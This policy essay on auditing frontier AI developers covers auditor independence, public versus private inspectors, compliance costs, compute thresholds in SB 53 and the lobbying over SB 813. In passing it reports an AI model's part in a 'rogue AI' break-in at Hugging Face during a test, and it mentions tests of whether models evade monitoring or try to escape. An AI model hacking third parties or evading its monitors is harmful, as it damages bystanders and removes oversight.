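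METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can have influence over an auditor without paying it a fee. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but an auditor that needs a company's models to search that company's logs depends on the company for both the evidence and the means of analysing it.

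Both states ban fees that depend on an audit's result, but this removes only the most direct financial pressure on auditors. A developer can still respond to a harsh report by hiring a different auditor the next year.

| What changed in Gujarat | An equivalent for AI | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigned the auditor | The state assigns licensed auditors to developers | There may be only a few qualified auditors for each kind of risk |
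| A central fund paid a fixed fee | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | Someone has to set a fee for very different companies |
| Engineers repeated some measurements | A second team repeats some tests and checks some records | A second team has to see the same secrets |
| Accurate auditors earned more | Auditors earn more when the second team confirms their findings | Many judgements about risk can't be confirmed |

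California's November report recommends considering the first of these. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a shared fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Such a fund would be fairly easy to set up for a handful of rich developers. The last two changes have received much less attention, although an assigned auditor could still save effort by doing a careless job if there are no repeat checks.

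The Gujarat design suits commitments about facts. A second team can count late reviews, check whether a company encrypted its weights or see whether outside testers got the time they were promised, much as the engineers measured smoke. It can't check a judgement that a model probably won't try to escape in the same way, because two honest experts may disagree and nobody can measure the right answer. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second team could then encourage them to guess what it would say. The bonus should therefore apply only to findings that the second team can check.

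### Secrecy, scarce experts and box-ticking

Developers have good reasons to fear that audits will leak. An auditor may see model weights, unreleased research, and test results that would help someone make a weapon, and might work at a rival the following year. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem, and Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections, such as letting a few members of the team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. These risks justify withholding details from the public, but not letting a company decide alone what to withhold. A regulator that sees the full report can apply a balancing test like the one British officials use.

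The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Wiblin, who strongly supports mandatory audits, concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and colleagues say that a full evaluation needs people who understand cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and should also examine incentives inside the company. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further because many of the best candidates have recently worked at a frontier developer. Organisations can pool their staff for one audit, and the state can begin with the few commitments whose failure would be worst. But if California licensed only three competent auditors, assigning them at random would differ little from rotating them.

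Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will run tests for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy is more doubtful. He and his colleagues found that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to get deeper changes. Both can be right, because a law can make a company let auditors in, but a thorough audit also needs an auditor who gains something from finding faults. Gujarat's factories were already under a legal duty, but the audits improved only when the auditors' incentives changed.

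Openness about methods would also help. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave editorial control with the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

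### When the auditor should work for the public

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and agility. That doubt is fair for most governments today. For the gravest risks, though, there is a good case for public officials doing at least part of the auditing.

Some evidence is too sensitive to share with a commercial firm. To judge whether a developer could keep out a hostile state's hackers, an auditor may need to know how they work, which is often classified. Some tests for biological weapons risks raise the same problem. A public auditor can hold the necessary clearances, use legal powers to demand documents and compare developers without worrying about losing future business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s,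 even though the industry has had a demanding inspectorate of its own for almost as long. Newsom's order raised the possibility of a similar arrangement for AI labs, but with private IVOs on site instead of officials.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating too much. American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that regulators had not fully understood the flight-control system involved. Congress then gave regulators more control over the employees who do such work. An independent AI auditor would be more separate from the company it audits than Boeing's employees were from Boeing, but it would still be doing the state's job while earning its income from the industry.

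Public auditors have weaknesses too. They pay less than AI companies, so they lose good staff, and a government may press them to be lenient towards a favoured company or harsh towards one that has annoyed it. Another body, perhaps a legislature's own watchdog, would also have to audit the public auditor.

A state could therefore divide audits between private auditors and public officials according to how much harm a wrong audit opinion would allow. Private auditors, assigned and paid through a fund, could check alert reviews, reporting deadlines and most of a developer's other commitments. Public officials could test the developer's defences against state hackers and its safeguards on weapons, and repeat a sample of the private auditors' work. If the officials found that a rule such as the seven-day review protected nobody, they could tell the regulator to change it. A private auditor hired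 to check compliance has no authority to do this.

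## How much burden is justified?

Audits, tests and reports take money and staff time, and customers bear some of the burden through higher prices or later products. The burden so far looks small for the largest frontier developers. But legislators also have to decide which companies and models the requirements should cover, and the computing threshold that three American states use leaves out some very capable models.

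### Proportionality and cost-benefit analysis

European courts judge whether a rule is proportionate by asking whether it helps to achieve its aim, whether a less burdensome rule would work equally well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. A rule that made developers publish their network diagrams to prove that their models are secure would probably fail the second test, because developers could prove the same thing by showing the diagrams to an inspector in confidence, without helping anyone steal the models.

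In a cost-benefit analysis, an agency multiplies the dollar damage from an accident by how much a rule reduces its probability, then compares the result with the cost of complying. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, but an agency can still calculate how large a reduction would justify the cost. If a testing rule costs the industry $50 million a year and is aimed at accidents that do $100 billion of damage, it breaks even by cutting the annual probability by 0.05 percentage points. For a $1 billion accident, about the smallest amount of property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, it would have to cut the probability by 5 percentage points. People may therefore disagree about whether a rule is too expensive because they are assuming accidents of different sizes.

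Australia's telecommunications law leaves more to judgement. Under section 112 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*, as it stood in April 2025, ACMA should use its powers over industry codes to address public-interest considerations without imposing "undue financial and administrative burdens" on the industry. Protecting the public can therefore cost companies something, as long as the burden isn't undue. ACMA has to consider how many customers would benefit, how many of them are households or small businesses, the companies' legitimate interests and the wider public interest. The Act doesn't assign weights to these factors, so ACMA doesn't have to show that the benefits exceed the costs in monetary terms.

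An AI regulator could borrow this formula but would need to change the list of factors. Most of the people a frontier model might endanger are not its developer's customers, so counting customers would understate the benefit of a safety rule. The regulator would also need some idea of what compliance costs to decide when a burden becomes undue, because the formula doesn't set that threshold.

### What compliance costs

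The best-known official estimate of paperwork costs comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It put the cost of complying at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price. Researchers reached these figures by listing the tasks and estimating the time and labour each would take. The estimate covers ordinary systems such as hiring software, so the percentages don't apply to a frontier model.

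For frontier developers, much of the cost is fixed. If a company needs 20 specialists to write its framework, run the assessments and deal with officials, at $500,000 each, the $10 million bill would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. These figures are only illustrative, and they can't yet be checked against a full year of spending because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

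Delay could be a far greater burden than staffing. Anthropic's Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Anthropic also warned in its securities filing that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it was in the news for postponing its next training run by at least six weeks, but index funds were buying the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that delay does no financial harm. The blogger also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so outsiders can't measure the delay properly.

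Anthropic chose these delays while its rivals continued as before. A waiting period for everyone, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, would reduce each developer's lead over the others by less. The remaining concern is foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. This argument is weaker for secrets that spies can steal before a release. The three state laws impose no waiting period, so they delay a release only if the required report is late.

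How much a company loses by disclosing secrets depends on who sees them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The dollar value of that evidence would depend on what rivals did with it, which Anthropic can only guess. The redactions spared Anthropic that loss, but they left the public with conclusions that only METR's staff could check.

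Duplicated audits are the easiest cost to avoid. From 2028, a large developer may need one auditor for Illinois, another for the White House Accord, and outside evaluators under the EU Code. All three might want the same alert log. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, excluding salaries, which is one of the few real figures for this work. Illinois's audits haven't begun, so nobody knows yet what one will cost.

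Small firms suffer most from fixed costs, since they have less revenue to spread them over. Legislators usually deal with this by exempting companies below a certain size.

### Where the thresholds fall

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these thresholds are meant to spare smaller companies and less capable systems. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and its AI Office can also designate models below that level.

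A computing threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then choosing safeguards based on the results. Legislators also liked the threshold because it covered few companies. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 more above 10²⁵.

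For some time the main worry was that fixed thresholds would soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expected one set at a tenth of the largest run to cover about 15 new models a year.

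In December 2026 Anthropic revealed the opposite problem. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家). McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. This matters legally because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

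### What falls away below 10²⁶

Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. The law's effect on a smaller model therefore depends on what else the company has built. The table's entries are inferences from the law's definitions and the list of duties in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

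| Duty under SB 53 | If the company also has a model above 10²⁶ | If it has never started one |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Still applies to a large developer, but the framework need cover only the bigger model | No duty |
| Publish a report when releasing the smaller model | No duty | No duty |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Only for the bigger model | No duty |
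| Report a critical safety incident | Only if the bigger model was involved | No duty |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Applies to statements about the bigger model | Only general deception law applies |
| Protect whistleblowers | Covers dangers from the bigger model and breaches of SB 53 | Only general employment law applies |

Anthropic is probably in the middle column. One commenter on LessWrong thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with "most". If so, the company must still have a framework, but it could legally release a very capable smaller model without the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so Illinois's auditors may have no reason to examine the smaller models either.

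The state laws were supposed to turn voluntary practices, such as publishing a safety framework, into duties, but they apparently don't do so for many of this year's Claude models. Anthropic may well keep publishing anyway, since it already has a framework and has signed the EU Code, and the EU's rules still cover models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

The gap may already have mattered. California's government said that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the computing threshold, but the state could also have meant the law's narrow definition of an incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says that Governor Newsom should have signed his tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Whether that would have helped depends on which explanation is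 right, because SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly but had the same main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, plus a minimum training cost of $100 million.

In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. State officials can't change the threshold themselves because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators dropped a plan to let the attorney general write rules and instead asked the Department of Technology for recommendations. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of "frontier models" during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Unless legislators change the definition, even that requirement wouldn't cover a capable model below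 the threshold.

### Computing power, revenue, spending or capability

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for models from large developers. McCandlish says this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. By Epoch AI's count, the change would raise the number of covered models from three to about 18. The burden should grow much less than the number of models, since many of the added models would come from companies that already have staff and procedures for the first three. But the lower threshold would help only temporarily. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in just over two years.

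| Threshold | Example | What makes it attractive | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁶ operations in the state laws | The developer knows it early | Efficient models |
| Revenue | $500 million in the state laws | Accountants can check it | A rich start-up with no sales |
| Spending | Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill that looks at $5 million on one model and $100 million across a year | It reflects resources better than sales do | A cheap model built on other companies' work |
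| Capability | Designation by the EU's AI Office | It comes closest to the danger | Abilities that tests fail to reveal |

Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one of whether its model is dangerous. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model above 10²⁶ operations and have no customers. It would escape both the framework duty and the fines in SB 53. Brookings notes that some observers also worry that companies will stay just below a threshold or restructure to avoid it. SB 53 makes avoidance by restructuring harder by including affiliates' revenue. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a company can end up below the compute threshold without trying to avoid it.

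An example from Kaplan illustrates why capability is a better guide than training compute. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 137 and its o3 scores 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 is one of the three models on Epoch AI's list above 10²⁶ operations, and o3 is not. If those estimates are right, the state threshold would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model.

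With a capability threshold, somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law could test badly. A general capability score also doesn't show whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Kaplan would combine capability scores with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based at the developer.

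Legislators could reduce the problem by making the decision in two steps. A company that spends heavily on AI development would have to run basic tests on every significant new model, whatever the model's size, and whether the heavier duties applied would depend on the results. Basic tests are fairly cheap, so this would cost the company little when a model is harmless, and a start-up that spends heavily would still have to run them even if it had no sales.

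### The bargaining over SB 813

Industry groups usually negotiate the details of a law long before it reaches a court, and California's SB 813 shows how much they can change. In July 2026 the bill still would have created a seven-member commission to write state safety standards. Supporters liked that a permanent body could update technical rules without new legislation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, another trade group, feared that companies would face conflicting standards in California, Ohio and Connecticut.

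Some of these complaints led to sensible changes. The committee's July amendments would have let a company reuse a report or audit from a substantially similar scheme, as long as it also met California's requirements. A rule like that removes duplicated work and keeps the protection. The committee also suggested that the commission could set up specialist working groups, which would have partly answered the Chamber's objection.

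Legislators went much further on 24 August. They removed the commission and both tiers of state standards, and made clear that audits were voluntary. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed this the next day but still opposed the bill. In its letter, BSA (2026) argued that:

- California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit;
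- the bill set too few minimum qualifications for them;
- the state should rely on international standards instead of its own;
- courts might treat a voluntary audit as something that every careful company should have, since the bill made the fact of an audit relevant in a lawsuit without explaining who decided which standards counted.

The last objection is the strongest, because a company that is told an audit is voluntary should know whether a jury can hold it against the company for not having one. BSA asked for a clause stating that the absence of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. The clause would have made the law clearer, but it would also have removed one of the few reasons to pay for an audit.

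The complaint about qualifications is harder to accept at face value, because the industry had just welcomed the removal of the body that would have written detailed standards. BSA says international bodies should write them, and notes that one committee has already published more than 20 standards on AI. International standards would save companies from meeting a different test in each state. But BSA also says such standards take a great deal of groundwork, so relying on them alone could leave California without a detailed test for years.

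Newsom signed the reduced bill on 9 September. Twelve weeks after legislators removed the state standards, a report from his administration recommended that the state write baseline standards. Companies that won the argument in August may therefore have to make it again in 2027, which would add to their burden.

### Relief in the European Union

The EU Code reduces the burden most when a model is similar to one that a company has already assessed. CSIS notes that a signatory doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar to a safe one, or if it can't find suitable experts. To count as similar, the new model must pose no materially different risk, score no higher on relevant quick tests, and have no known feature likely to make it more dangerous. It is good that this relief depends on risk, but the quick tests are its weak point because two models can get the same score and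 behave differently outside the test.

The Code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and may exempt them from some reporting. The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized company requires fewer than 250 staff and either modest sales or a modest balance sheet. A start-up with 200 employees, hardly any customers and a lot of investors' money might qualify. The American revenue threshold has the same weakness. Fewer reports make sense for such a company if its models are ordinary, but not if one of them is among the most capable in the world, because the company's small size doesn't make that model any safer for the public.

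The largest relief in 2026 was the postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for systems such as hiring software will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, according to the European Commission. For AI built into regulated products, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay gives companies time to prepare, and the technical standards they need may be ready by then, but job applicants must wait 16 more months for the protection. The postponement doesn't affect the duties on frontier models.

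### Who pays when duties are lighter?

Supporters of lighter duties argue that strict rules also harm people. If a review delays a model that would have helped doctors with difficult cases, some patients are harmed without ever knowing it. Expensive duties could also leave the field to the few companies that can afford them. Some proposed duties may not work. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open models.

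Critics reply that relief for companies leaves others to deal with the consequences of accidents. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test but still had to investigate the break-in. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened SB 53. Legislators hear much more about a rule's costs than about the people it might protect, because companies can describe those costs in detail, while the people often don't know that the rule might protect them.

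The prospect of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage would go bankrupt with most of its victims unpaid. Economists normally expect companies to take the right precautions if they have to pay for the harm they cause, and this works fairly well for ordinary accidents. Lighter duties are therefore easiest to defend where the possible harm is limited and the victims could recover their losses.

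Both sides could agree to cut repeated work. One framework could meet the requirements of three states and the EU, and one audit could serve several regulators, without making any model less safe. But exempting a capable model from testing because it was cheap to train would save the developer a modest sum while exposing the public to an unmeasured risk.
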